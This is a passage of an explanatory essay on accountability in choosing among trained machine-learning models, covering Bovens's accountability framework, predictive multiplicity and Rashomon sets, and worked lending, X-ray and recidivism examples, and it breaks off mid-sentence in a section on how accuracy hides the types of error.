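# Accountability in Choosing Between Trained Machine-Learning Models

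## What model selection is, and what it means to be accountable for it

Model selection is the step in a machine-learning project where people choose which of several trained models to deploy or report. A model is a rule that a computer has fitted to past examples. It uses the facts of a new case to make a prediction, such as the probability that a borrower will default. Developers usually train many models and score each on examples they kept out of training before choosing one. All the models they could choose, including the one they pick, are *candidate models*, and their reasons for picking it are the *rationale*.

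Lenders, hospitals and courts act on models' predictions, so the choice among candidate models can determine whether a particular person gets a loan or a second scan. The people affected, and anyone who supervises the developers, therefore have reason to ask why one model was chosen over another. Accountability for model selection means that somebody has to answer that question.

### From loan records to one deployed model

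A hypothetical lender has records of 60,000 past loans, each marked repaid or defaulted. A small team trains models on 40,000 of them, uses another 10,000 for validation, which means comparing the models with one another, and keeps the last 10,000 for a final test. It tries three algorithms: logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts about the borrower; random forests, which average many decision trees; and gradient boosting, which builds trees one after another, each correcting the errors of earlier trees. Each algorithm has *hyperparameters*, settings that the developer fixes before training, such as the depth of a tree. The team tries twenty combinations of these settings per algorithm. Random forests and gradient boosting also depend on a random seed, the number that starts the computer's random-number generator and so determines, for example, which loans go into which tree. The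 team runs each combination for these two algorithms with five seeds. Logistic regression gives the same result with any seed, so it needs only one run per combination. That makes 20 + 100 + 100 = 220 candidates.

The team then computes a validation score for each model. Suppose it uses the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model rates a randomly drawn defaulter as riskier than a randomly drawn repayer. The best, a boosted model, scores 0.781, and a dozen others score at least 0.779. The team deploys the top one, refuses applicants whose predicted probability of default exceeds 20%, and deletes the other 219 models.

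*Model Selection's Disparate Impact in Real-World Deep Learning Applications* (Forde, Cooper and colleagues, 2021) defines model selection as choosing which model to deploy after training and validation. The paper points out that this takes human judgment as well as computation, since people pick the measure of "best" and interpret the results. It also notes that engineers often deploy the model from one specific training run when they could combine models from several.

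People had made many choices long before the 220 scores came in. They had decided that a loan ninety days late counts as a default, which facts about borrowers to use, what to do with incomplete records, and which three algorithms and range of settings to try. Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*, describe training as an inner loop, in which the computer fits a model, inside an outer loop that searches over hyperparameters. The outer loop needs settings of its own, such as the spacing of the grid of values to try, so when the search is automated, people choose those settings instead of choosing the hyperparameters directly.

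In a real bank, different people would probably make these choices. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) describes a pipeline in which one group may formulate the problem and gather data, another choose the type of model, another train and compare models, and another monitor the deployed system. Developers often repeat this sequence until a model meets their threshold. Strictly, only the comparison of trained models is model selection, but the earlier choices determine which models are available to compare, so an account of the selection would be incomplete without them.

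### Choices with reasons and choices without

Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025), in *Systemizing Multiplicity*, sort developers' choices by what the developer understood when making them. An *intentional* choice is made deliberately and with knowledge of its effect. The lender's team might, for example, cap the depth of its trees so that a loan officer can follow them. A *conventional* choice is made because of fashion, convenience or a lack of alternatives. The team may have tried gradient boosting because everyone else in credit scoring uses it. An *arbitrary* choice has no predictable relationship to the finished model, and the seed is the standard example. Ganesh and colleagues do not count a choice as intentional if the developer knows its effect but acts from necessity, as when only one pre-trained model is available.

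Few real choices are purely of one kind. For example, many developers use 42 as the seed, which follows a convention even though the number's effect is arbitrary.

Sorting choices this way matters because it limits what rationale a developer could honestly give. The reason for an intentional choice exists before training. A conventional choice also has a reason, but it concerns the developer's habits more than the borrowers. Ganesh and colleagues warn that shared conventions make different developers' models behave alike, so an applicant refused by one lender may be refused by every other lender too. An arbitrary choice has no reason until the team has trained several models and compared them. The team can have a reason to prefer one seed only at model selection, for example because seed 3 came out 0.001 ahead of seed 4.

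### The 2021 proposal

Forde and colleagues proposed making model selection accountable in the closing discussion of their 2021 paper, which they presented as a workshop talk. They had trained fifty chest X-ray classifiers that differed only in their seed, and found that the gap between men and women in detected disease varied from one classifier to the next. They wrote that exposing selection decisions and the rationales behind them "enables the opportunity to hold those decisions accountable". They said little more about the idea in the paper and promised to formalise it in future work. On their poster, they described it as specifying and justifying the preferences that drive the selection. The X-ray experiment is evidence that the choice of model matters, but the paper does not test whether exposing rationales would change what developers do.

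A second hope in the same discussion is that automated machine learning (AutoML), software that searches for good models with little human input, might free selection from "the whims of human choice". This fits poorly with the first hope, because if nobody chose the model, nobody has a rationale to expose. AutoML also doesn't remove human choice, since whoever configures the search is still choosing.

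Three of the five authors, Cooper, Forde and De Sa, worked with Yucheng Lu on a related problem, the reliability of conclusions that researchers draw from such searches. In the hyperparameter paper, Cooper and colleagues show that one search made a popular training algorithm, Adam, look worse than simpler rivals, while a search that also tuned another of Adam's settings made it look just as good. They define a *log* as a record of every choice and measurement in a search, complete enough for someone else to rerun it. They also prove that a particular search procedure cannot lead to contradictory conclusions within a fixed limit on computing time. A log of the lender's 220 runs would hold the code, seeds, settings and scores, but not the team's reasons for its choices. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often have a good rationale in mind but don't write down its details.

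Cooper's (2024) doctoral dissertation, *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness*, connects arbitrary outcomes of model selection with legal concerns about arbitrary decisions, for instance in due process. It also measures how much models from one training process disagree about a single person. This work makes the problem more precise, but the account of who owes an explanation to whom comes from the 2022 paper, which draws on political science for its answer.

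### An actor and a forum

Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, was writing in 2007 about the European Union. Critics accused it of accountability deficits, but the word had come to mean so many things that it was hard to establish whether a deficit existed. Bovens narrows it to a social relation. An actor has an obligation to explain and justify some conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a person, such as a superior or a journalist, or a body, such as a parliament, a court or an audit office. Bovens counts seven elements. In the lender's case they would look like this:

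| Element in Bovens's definition | In the loan project |
| --- | --- |
| An actor and a forum | The lender, or the manager who approved the model, facing a bank supervisor, a court or an internal review board |
| An obligation | A law, contract or company rule under which the lender must account for the choice |
| Explanation and justification | Reasons for deploying this candidate and not one of the dozen within 0.002 of it |
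| Conduct | The act of choosing, including the choice of AUC as the score and the decision to stop at 220 |
| Questions | The forum asks how the rejected candidates would have treated certain applicants, and gets an answer |
| Judgement | The forum can find the reasons inadequate |
| Possible consequences | The lender may have to change models, reconsider refused applicants or pay a fine |

Some scholars dispute the last element and hold that reporting and debate are enough. Bovens insists on at least the possibility of sanctions, because it distinguishes giving an account from volunteering information. He prefers the wider word "consequences", since an ombudsman who cannot punish can still get a wrong put right.

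By this standard, publishing one's reasons is not enough for accountability. Bovens treats transparency as a precondition, because it gives a forum information but doesn't require any specific forum to examine it. Consultation isn't accountability either. Asking borrowers' groups beforehand which model they would prefer is participation, whereas accountability concerns what the actor has already done. The 2021 proposal, which claims to offer only an "opportunity", covers the informing stage by exposing decisions, but someone would still have to arrange the questioning and judging.

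The lender probably has no obligation to account for its choice of model. Bovens wrote about public bodies, which often have a formal duty to report, whereas a private firm has such a duty only where a law, a contract or its own rules create one. Even if the lender had this duty, its team has deleted 219 candidates, so it could not tell a forum how they would have treated a refused applicant unless it had kept a log from which to retrain them. The forum would also need a standard for judging the choice. Courts have statutes and precedents, which is why Bovens calls legal accountability the least ambiguous kind, but it is much less clear what would count as a bad reason for preferring a model that scores 0.781 to one that scores 0.780. Forums may also disagree with one another, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. A supervisor might care about losses, a court about discrimination and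 a borrowers' association about refusals, and each could favour a different candidate.

### Four barriers

Helen Nissenbaum, a co-author of the 2022 paper, warned in 1996 that reliance on computers was eroding accountability. Following the philosopher Joel Feinberg, Nissenbaum considers a person to blame for a harm if that person caused it through some faulty action. Accountability means that those to blame step forward to answer for the harm. Nissenbaum named four barriers to accountability: many hands, "bugs", the computer as scapegoat, and ownership without liability. Cooper and colleagues find all four in machine learning.

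*Many hands* is the difficulty of finding the responsible person when many contributed. If the lender refuses a creditworthy applicant, the cause may lie with the analyst who defined default, the developer who ran the search, the manager who approved the result, or an outside company whose software they all relied on. Bovens describes four ways for a forum to deal with this. It can treat the organisation as the actor, start at the top of the hierarchy, hold any member responsible for the whole, or work out each individual's share. Treating the organisation as the actor is easiest in the lender's case, and courts often do this. But the lender can give its reasons only if somebody inside the firm can still reconstruct them.

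The "bugs" excuse and the scapegoat excuse reinforce each other. Developers have long presented software errors as inevitable, and a statistical model errs even when everyone has done good work. In Cooper and colleagues' example of a model that is 94% accurate, developers can call any single mistake part of the expected 6% and treat that margin as natural, although it results from human decisions. If others reject that excuse, developers can call the mistake a bug. They can also blame chance. The 2022 paper cites the X-ray experiment as an example: reordering the training data changes the model, and people attribute the differences to randomness inherent in the technology, even though someone decided how many seeds to try and which run to keep.

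Ownership without liability is a more direct barrier to accountability. Firms claim their systems as property, sometimes citing trade secrecy to refuse outside auditors, but use their terms of service to disclaim responsibility for harm.

Blame fits model selection poorly in that a choice may cause harm without clearly being faulty. If a dozen candidate models are within 0.002 of the winner, the choice among them may well have caused an applicant's refusal, since another model would have led to approval. Under Bovens's relation, the actor owes an explanation even if no fault has been established, and the questioning can bring out any fault. Cooper and colleagues regard the two conceptions as compatible because blame helps to identify the actors and harm helps to identify who deserves a place in the forum. They reduce the framework to four parameters (who is accountable, for what, to whom,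 under which circumstances) and leave the concrete values to future work, much as the 2021 paper had left its formal definition.

They think the barriers can be overcome. Their remedies include audits at each stage of the pipeline and strict liability, under which a firm compensates victims even if nobody has proved fault. Strict liability would shift the cost of a bad choice from the borrower to the lender, but it would not by itself require the lender to give a reason.

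### Explaining a prediction, explaining a model, justifying a choice

Johnson argues in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Making* that public debate has focused on algorithms and their opacity, and so works with too narrow an idea of accountability. The usual remedy for opacity is explanation, but the lender could fully explain a prediction and the model behind it without justifying its choice of that model. Suppose it refuses an applicant whose predicted probability of default is 23%. To explain the prediction, it can name the smallest change that would have brought the figure under the 20% cutoff, such as $3,000 less debt. To explain the model, it can describe which facts count for all applicants and how much. To justify the choice of model, it has to give reasons for deploying this one rather than any of the 219 others it had, some of which might have put the same applicant at 18%.

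In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, a law-review article, Selbst and Barocas (2018) acknowledge that explanations of single outcomes are valuable because people can use them to do better next time. But such explanations, they argue, leave the rules unquestioned and shift responsibility for bad outcomes from the designers to the people affected. Explaining the model's logic at least reveals the rules. It is still difficult to show that the rules are justified, and people usually rely on intuition to decide whether they are.

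Intuition is sometimes enough to spot a problem with a model. Selbst and Barocas recall a model for predicting complications of pneumonia that associated asthma with a *lower* risk of death. Anyone with a little medical knowledge could see that something was wrong. The association arose because asthmatic patients reached hospital earlier and received more intensive care. If the model had instead relied on a history of skin cancer, nobody could have said at a glance whether that was an artefact or a discovery. Much of the value of machine learning lies in patterns that people would not have thought of, and intuition is not enough to judge those patterns.

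Selbst and Barocas also ask "Why are these the rules?" and look for the answer in the development process. A lender that wants to avoid defaults will have its model predict default, while one that wants profit may have it predict profit per applicant. A firm that hopes to reach overlooked borrowers may look for new kinds of data. Cost, available staff and competition narrow the options further. Lenders may also use the output differently. One creditor might automatically refuse everyone above a 50% risk, while a credit union might send applicants between 40% and 60% to a loan officer. An outsider could not learn most of this from the finished model, so developers have to write it down, and somebody else needs access to that record, either through a public impact statement or when an event such as a lawsuit triggers disclosure.

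Their courtroom hypothetical shows how the documents could be used. A credit model uses social-media data, predicts default reliably and disadvantages Black applicants, who sue. The plaintiffs' lawyer asks the lead engineer what social media has to do with creditworthiness, and the engineer can only reply that the data show a connection. The lender would lose at that point under a rule that demands an intuitive link. With documentation, the engineer might show that the team tested the model with and without the social-media data, and that including the data reduced the disparity. Or the documents might show that more intuitive features would have performed about as well but were too difficult or costly to measure.

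Selbst and Barocas write about development as a whole, and most of the choices they discuss come before any comparison of trained models. Yet the engineer's best evidence concerns a model that the lender did not deploy. That evidence is a rationale for model selection, since it explains why the team kept one of the two candidates it compared.

The hypothetical is favourable because it assumes a careful team and useful files. Selbst and Barocas concede that some models will be hard to understand intuitively or judge morally even when the documentation is complete. They also do not assume that a documented reason is a sufficient one. They consider reducing a racial disparity a worthwhile goal, but they find it harder to say when saving money is a good enough reason, and would probably decide that on the facts of each case.

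## Models that score alike and decide differently

The hypothetical lender had thirteen models with AUCs between 0.779 and 0.781. The team's choice among them matters mainly if they would refuse different applicants. Two models can make the same number of mistakes about different people, and then the choice between them determines who gets a loan. The number of people affected varies widely between datasets and also depends on the counting method.

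### The Rashomon set

In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman pointed out that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which several people give credible but incompatible accounts of one crime. A *Rashomon set* is the set of models whose measured performance is within a stated tolerance of a reference model's.

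Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, give a formal definition for classifiers, which are models that sort cases into classes such as "will repay" and "will default". Their reference is a baseline model h₀, the one a developer would normally deploy. Write R(h) for a model's error rate, the share of cases it gets wrong. For a tolerance ε, the Rashomon set contains every model h of the chosen type for which

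R(h) ≤ R(h₀) + ε

If the baseline model gets 20% of cases wrong and the tolerance is one percentage point, every model of that type with an error rate of 21% or less is in the set. Marx and colleagues usually set the tolerance above zero, because a model that does slightly worse on past data may do better once deployed. They suggest making the tolerance large enough that the set probably includes the model that will perform best once deployed.

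Ganesh and colleagues find definitions of this kind too narrow. Much of the formal work considers one type of model, one prepared dataset and one measure of performance, although developers choose all three. Under their definition, two models belong to the same set if they are close on every measure the developer cares about, with a separate tolerance for each measure. A lender, for example, could require its models to be close on both AUC and the share of applicants they approve.

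The lender's thirteen models are only the part of the Rashomon set that its team trained. Researchers can list the whole set for some simple types of model, such as small decision trees, but not for neural networks. For those, they usually retrain with different seeds, settings or data and treat the models that score well as a sample of the set. The number of people about whom the sampled models disagree is a minimum, since models that nobody trained might disagree about more.

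### Ambiguity and discrepancy

*Predictive multiplicity* occurs when models that perform almost equally well give the same person different predictions. Marx and colleagues measure it in two ways. *Ambiguity* is the share of people for whom at least one model in the Rashomon set gives a different prediction from the baseline model. *Discrepancy* is the largest share of people whose predictions would change if the developer replaced the baseline model with one other model from the set.

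Suppose the lender tests five models on ten past borrowers, six of whom repaid (R) and four of whom defaulted (D). M1 is the baseline. Bold letters mark wrong predictions.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Correct | Differs from M1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outcome | R | R | R | R | R | R | D | D | D | D | | |
| M1 | R | R | R | R | **D** | R | D | D | **R** | D | 8 | – |
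| M2 | R | R | R | R | **D** | R | D | D | D | **R** | 8 | 2 |
| M3 | R | R | R | **D** | R | **D** | D | D | D | D | 8 | 4 |
| M4 | R | R | R | R | R | **D** | D | D | **R** | D | 8 | 2 |
| M5 | R | R | **D** | **D** | R | R | D | **R** | D | D | 7 | 5 |

With a tolerance of zero, the set consists of M1 to M4. M3 differs from M1 on four people, more than M2 or M4 does, so discrepancy is 40%. At least one model differs from M1 on each of persons 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10, so ambiguity is 50%. Raising the tolerance to ten percentage points adds M5 to the set. Discrepancy rises to 50%, and ambiguity rises to 70% because M5 also differs from M1 on persons 3 and 8. Only persons 1, 2 and 7 would get the same prediction whichever model the lender chose.

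When only two predictions are possible, two models can disagree about a person only if one of them is wrong. Discrepancy therefore cannot exceed the sum of the two models' error rates, which is at most 2R(h₀) + ε. This limit is lower when the baseline model is more accurate. In the table, the limit is 40% without M5 and 50% with it, and the models reach it in both cases.

Marx and colleagues applied both measures to data on defendants whom US courts had assessed with COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending. They fitted their own linear classifiers, which add up weighted facts about a person. To compute ambiguity, they searched for the most accurate linear classifier that would reverse a given person's prediction, and repeated this for each person. They counted the person if that classifier's error rate was within the tolerance. At a tolerance of one percentage point, ambiguity was 44%.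 A single competing model gave more than 17% of people a different prediction than the most accurate model did.

Both measures count only changes in the predicted class. Suppose one model gives an applicant a 23% chance of default and another gives 18%. With a cutoff of 20%, the lender would refuse the applicant under the first model and approve them under the second, but a lender with a 25% cutoff would approve them under both. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) therefore extends the definitions to risk estimates. It counts everyone whose estimate changes by at least a chosen amount. If that amount is five percentage points, this applicant counts whichever cutoff the lender uses.

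### Fifty X-ray classifiers

The experiment behind the 2021 accountability proposal shows the same thing happening to groups. Forde and colleagues used different seeds to train fifty versions of CheXNet, a neural network that detects abnormalities, or "findings", in chest X-rays. All fifty started from the same pre-trained network, so the seed changed only the order of the training images.

The researchers compared the results by AUC and by true positive rate. AUC measures only how well a model ranks X-rays with a finding above X-rays without one, so computing it requires no cutoff. A perfect model would score 1 and guessing would score 0.5. But a hospital needs a cutoff score above which the system alerts a doctor. The *true positive rate* is the share of patients with the finding whose score is above that cutoff. If 100 women have a lung mass and the model flags 70 of them, its true positive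 rate for women is 0.70.

The fifty models had almost the same AUC. The spread was widest for the finding called Mass, where the best and worst models differed by only 0.0227. True positive rates differed far more. The gap between men and women reached 0.2892 for one finding, which amounts to missing about 29 more of every 100 patients with that finding in the worse-served sex. The size of the gap also depended on the seed, and for one finding it varied by 0.2258 across the fifty models.

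These are the most extreme values among the findings tested, so they overstate the typical case. The test groups could also be small, since Forde and colleagues required just over 50 cases of a finding in each sex. With so few cases, one patient moves the rate by about two percentage points. They also set a separate cutoff for each model, so some of the variation may come from the cutoffs rather than from how the models rank patients. But a hospital would have to set a cutoff too, and comparing the models by AUC would not have shown it that the choice of seed affected women and men differently.

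### Patients and prisoners

In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) looked at individual predictions. They trained 1,500 classifiers on five kinds of medical image: abdominal CT scans, blood cells, breast ultrasound, retinal scans and chest X-rays. For each combination of dataset and network design, they trained fifty models that differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer.

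Lockfisch and colleagues treated a model as equal to the best one if the confidence intervals for the two models' accuracy overlapped, rather than fixing a tolerance in advance. Of the 1,000 models in the main experiments, only two failed this test. The test is lenient, especially on small datasets. The breast ultrasound test set has 156 images, and models whose accuracy differed by as much as 16% still counted as equal. They also tried McNemar's test, which is based on the cases where two models differ. Under that test, for one network design on abdominal CT, only 12.2% of the other models were indistinguishable from the best one on the test images. Every combination of network design and dataset still had some such models, so even the stricter test did not identify a single best model.

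The share of images on which the fifty models were not unanimous ranged from 1.2% for blood cells with one design to 50% for breast ultrasound with another. Much of this range is due to how hard the tasks are. The blood-cell models were about 99% accurate and so had little room to disagree, whereas the ultrasound models got more than one image in ten wrong.

Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, reach a more reassuring result using data from RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to assess whether someone is likely to reoffend. They assembled records of 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019, with 43 facts about each person and whether that person returned to prison for a crime committed within five years. Their models are simple scoring systems that add up whole-number points, with a rule that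 progress in rehabilitation can never raise a person's score. They searched for models whose error was within one percentage point of the best model's and whose error rates differed little between groups by age, sex and nationality. They found 78 such models and tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019.

They measured disagreement by *self-consistency*, which comes from Cooper's work on arbitrariness. A person's self-consistency is the chance that two models drawn at random from the pool make the same prediction about that person. In the loan table, two models predict that person 5 will default and three predict repayment. Of the ten possible pairs of models, four agree, so self-consistency is 40%. In the Catalan data, average self-consistency was 91%. All 78 models agreed about nearly 70% of the people, and most of the remaining people had scores close to the cutoff.

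To judge whether 91% is high, Singh and Castillo worked out how low the average could have been. If r out of K models are wrong about a person, r(K − r) pairs of models disagree about that person. For a given total number of errors, the number of disagreeing pairs is greatest when the errors are spread as evenly as possible over people. Let μ be the average number of models that are wrong about a person, and let d be the part of μ after the decimal point. Then

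average self-consistency ≥ 1 − [μ(K − μ) − d(1 − d)] / [K(K − 1)/2]

The five loan models make 11 errors about ten people, so μ is 1.1 and the lower bound on their average agreement is 58%. Their actual average is 64% because several of the errors concern the same people. If 78 models each misjudged 30% of people, their average could be as low as 57%. The Catalan models were far above their bound because they tended to misjudge the same people, even though they weighted the facts quite differently.

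Singh and Castillo conclude that having many good models need not lead to severe multiplicity. That seems right, but their figures are not directly comparable with the 44% from COMPAS. Marx and colleagues searched for a model that would reverse each person's prediction, whereas Singh and Castillo counted disagreements among the models their search produced. Other models in the Rashomon set might have reversed the prediction for more people. Singh and Castillo's fairness and rehabilitation rules also excluded many models that would otherwise have qualified. The remaining 30% of their test group is still more than 500 people.

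### More freedom and a missing reason

Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022), in *Model Multiplicity*, conclude that developers choosing among equally accurate models can pursue other values without losing accuracy. For example, a lender with several models that predict default equally well can pick the one that treats groups most evenly, or one that its staff can understand. It can also pick one that relies on facts applicants can change, so that refused applicants have a realistic way to qualify later.

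The "no cost" claim holds only for models that perform equally well. Black and colleagues mean differences like that between 97.8989% and 97.8990%, and they accept that what counts as equal depends on the use. A lender would have to decide whether two models that differ by 0.002 in AUC count as equal. Looking for a better model also takes time and money, and a developer who selects on accuracy alone is unlikely to find one by chance.

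Developers used to be able to justify a model by saying it was the most accurate, which is reason enough if only one model fits that description. But when several models are equally accurate, a refused applicant can ask why the lender didn't use one that would have approved her. Black and colleagues also conclude that the lender owes her a justification, and that accuracy can no longer provide it.

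Other scholars are less troubled. The legal scholar Pauline Kim argues that nobody is entitled to have one model chosen over an equally accurate alternative, so a person who loses out under a fairer model has no complaint. Black and colleagues answer that, by the same logic, accuracy doesn't require any particular refusal either. Creel and Hellman hold that arbitrary decisions become a moral problem when the same arbitrary model excludes someone everywhere. On this view, differences between models can help, because a person refused by one lender may do better with the next. Black and colleagues cite a study of 500,000 credit files in which 29% of consumers had scores from the three US credit bureaus that differed by at least 50 points. Those differences give some people a second chance, but the legal scholars Citron and Pasquale took them as a sign that the bureaus' assessments were largely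 arbitrary.

Black and colleagues argue against Creel and Hellman by pointing to American credit laws, which are meant to prevent careless decisions whether or not the applicant can go elsewhere. But as they acknowledge, those laws mostly require a lender to explain a refusal. The lender has to justify how it decides only when it faces a claim of discriminatory effect. The laws therefore give clearer support to the idea that lenders should have good reasons than to the idea that they owe those reasons to each refused applicant.

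The argument also applies to some people more than others. Black and colleagues write that, in theory, there is always an equally accurate model that would reverse a person's prediction, though a developer may be unable to find it. For 56% of people in the COMPAS data, no linear model within one percentage point in accuracy reversed the prediction. An applicant whom six of the lender's thirteen models would approve has a stronger complaint than one whom all thirteen would refuse. In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) propose measuring this disagreement between models with a conflict ratio for each person. They argue that the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report accuracy for specific persons as well as overall, and that conflict between good models is a suitable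 measure. They base this on the Act's wording and purpose, since there was no case law.

To restore a justification for the choice of model, Black and colleagues want developers to write down a *meta-rule*, a set of criteria that the model must meet, with reasons for each. In their example, a loan model must be over 95% accurate, use only recent banking activity and have nearly equal true positive rates across groups. If several models pass, the developer can take a majority vote among them, draw one at random for everyone, or draw a new one for each case. Black and colleagues distinguish a random choice, which someone has deliberately left to chance, from an arbitrary one, which nobody thought about. A government agency that must treat people consistently might prefer a majority vote. Competing lenders might each draw their own model, so that the same applicant is not refused everywhere.

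### Can developers make the disagreement go away?

A developer might reply that no one needs to justify choosing one model if the final system uses all of them. Majority voting also often improves accuracy. In the loan table, a majority vote of the five models is right about every borrower, though each model alone is wrong about two or three.

Votes among smaller groups of models can also disagree. A vote among M1, M2 and M4 predicts that person 5 will default, whereas a vote among M1, M3 and M4 predicts that the same person will repay. Both combinations, called ensembles, are right about eight people out of ten. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, examine this problem in language models. Cost often keeps ensembles small, and two small ensembles from the same Rashomon set can label a borderline case differently.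 They score each case by how far the ensemble's average prediction lies from the cutoff, and subtract a penalty if small changes to the input move the individual models' predictions. Cases with low scores go to a person for review. In their experiments, this let through far fewer mistakes than checking a single model, with a moderate increase in the number of cases to review. They also prove that when the whole Rashomon set is stable on a case, an ensemble becomes increasingly likely to give that case a similarly high score as the ensemble grows.

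Adding models to an ensemble helps only if their predictions differ. *Evaluating Ensemble Methods for Algorithmic Stability Under Data Perturbations* (2026) considers ensembles built from a whole Rashomon set and warns that the models in it are not guaranteed to make diverse predictions. A set of decision trees may contain many that look different but make identical predictions on the test data, and adding those to a vote changes nothing. Voting can also make a system harder to understand. Singh and Castillo reject it for prisons partly because staff can follow one points system much more easily than 78 at once.

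Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, edit the models' predictions until they agree. Their most effective method builds on an argument by Roth and colleagues that if two models differ substantially about a whole group of cases, at least one of them can be improved for that group. It works in these steps:

1. Find the pair of models whose predictions differ most on the validation data, and collect the cases where one gives a clearly higher probability than the other.
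2. Use the actual outcomes to see which of the two did worse on those cases.
3. Shift that model's predictions for those cases, partly towards the outcomes and partly towards the original average of all the models.
4. Keep the shift only if it reduces the model's error, and apply it to new cases where the two models differ in the same direction.
5. Repeat with the next pair.

They tried this with 25 models on each of four datasets, including COMPAS. The rate at which two models differed by more than five percentage points fell by 99.8% on COMPAS and by 90.5% on the dataset with the smallest reduction. Accuracy was between 0.7% lower and 2.6% higher than with a plain average of the 25 models.

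Unlike voting, this method can give a refused applicant a reason for preferring one prediction to another. The lender could say that it corrected the model that would have approved her because that model had done worse on similar cases. The method requires enough similar cases in the validation data, though, and part of each correction pulls the model towards the average whether or not the average is right. It also does not detect mistakes that all 25 models share. Haghighat and colleagues address those separately, by comparing each model's predictions with the outcomes of the most similar validation cases. On its own, that step reduced accuracy on all four datasets, perhaps because they used only five neighbours for each case.

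Another of their methods is harder to defend in a setting like criminal justice. It finds training cases whose recorded outcome strongly contradicts the models' average prediction, reverses the recorded outcome and, in the full version, retrains the models. This corrects the data if the record was a clerical error, but if the record was right, a person who stayed out of prison when the models predicted otherwise is now recorded as having gone back. The models may then agree more because the method has removed evidence of their errors.

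Developers can also let the system abstain when models disagree. Lockfisch and colleagues tested ensembles of two, five and ten models that made a prediction only if every member agreed, and left the remaining images to experts. For abdominal CT with one network design, the share of stable predictions rose from 95.9% for a single model to 97.5% for an ensemble of ten, but for breast ultrasound with the same design it fell from 90.0% to 87.9%. Abstaining also means fewer people get a prediction. In the loan table, M1 to M4 agree on only five of the ten borrowers, and adding M5 reduces that to three. Models that agree can also all be wrong, as they were on some of the chest X-rays.

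Someone must still decide the cases on which a system abstains. Banerjee and colleagues assume in their analysis that the human reviewer gets them right. Singh and Castillo cite evidence that both laypeople and experts overestimate the risk of reoffending, so a reviewer may be inclined to say no to borderline prisoners.

Singh and Castillo propose resolving disagreements in the person's favour instead. Each prisoner gets the lowest risk score that any model in the pool assigns, in line with the criminal-law principle that doubt should benefit the accused. Compared with their ordinary scoring model, this reduced the share of non-reoffenders wrongly labelled as likely to reoffend from 43.0% to 27.8%, but raised the share of reoffenders missed from 17.0% to 31.1%. The current RisCanvi model misses far more, 84.3%. The rule also had higher balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy for reoffenders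 and for non-reoffenders) than voting or random choice, which they say is partly because most people do not reoffend. Their case for the rule depends on who suffers from a mistake, and they make it only for punitive decisions. A lender that followed the rule would approve anyone whom any of its models approved, and would bear the losses itself.

The 2026 methods can reduce disagreement between models, direct attention to the people it affects, or settle it by a stated principle, but they all start from a pool of models that somebody put together. Haghighat and colleagues used five kinds of algorithm with fixed ranges of settings and kept the 25 models with the best validation scores, although chance influences such scores. Singh and Castillo kept models from ten runs of a search that favoured equal error rates. Lockfisch and colleagues varied only the starting weights of one layer, so their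 ensembles could not reveal disagreements that a different network design would have caused. Someone also has to set the tolerance, decide how much agreement is enough and choose who handles the remaining cases.

These decisions can change the outcome for a particular person. If the lender applied the lowest-risk rule to models M1 through M4, it would refuse persons 7 and 8, but if it widened the tolerance to include M5, it would approve person 8. A lender that wanted to report few conflicts could fill its pool with near-copies of one model, which would agree about almost everyone.

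## How the winner is picked: the measure, chance and the number of tries

Most teams that deploy a single model say they chose it because it scored best. The lender's boosted model did have the highest AUC of the 220 candidates, but this reason is incomplete. Another model might have come first if the team had used a different measure, drawn different validation loans, or searched harder with another algorithm.

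### Best at what?

Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, asked workers on an online platform for small paid tasks which of three hypothetical models for skin-cancer screening would be morally more desirable in real hospitals. The first was 94% accurate overall, with 89% for women and 99% for men. The second was 91% accurate overall, with 90% for women and 92% for men. The third was 86% accurate for both women and men. Participants gave more weight to accuracy, and less to equality, than when a similar question concerned flu symptoms.

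Accuracy counts a missed cancer and a false alarm as one error each, so the participants could not tell which kind of mistake each model made. Forde and colleagues changed the disease to breast cancer, which is far more common in women. They argued that the second model might then be the better choice, because its extra percentage point of accuracy for women could mean fewer missed cancers overall.

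Whether it does depends on how the errors divide. Suppose a hospital screens 10,000 women and 10,000 men, of whom 500 women and 10 men have cancer. These invented figures fit the accuracies of all three models:

| Model | Overall accuracy | Missed cancers | False alarms | All errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 94% | 205 | 995 | 1,200 |
| Second | 91% | 102 | 1,698 | 1,800 |
| Third | 86% | 26 | 2,774 | 2,800 |

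In this example, the least accurate model misses the fewest cancers. The same accuracies could also come from figures in which the first model is both the most accurate and misses the fewest cancers, so we can't tell from accuracy alone which model misses the fewest. A useless model that labelled everyone healthy would be more than 97% accurate, which is higher than any of the three.

Even with the full table, someone has to decide how many false alarms are as bad as one missed cancer. Replacing the first model with the second prevents 103 missed cancers and causes 703 more false alarms, or about seven for each additional cancer found. Replacing the second with the third causes about fourteen for each additional cancer found. A hospital should therefore choose the first model if it considers one missed cancer as bad as five false alarms, the second if it considers it as bad as ten, and the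 third if it considers it as bad as twenty.

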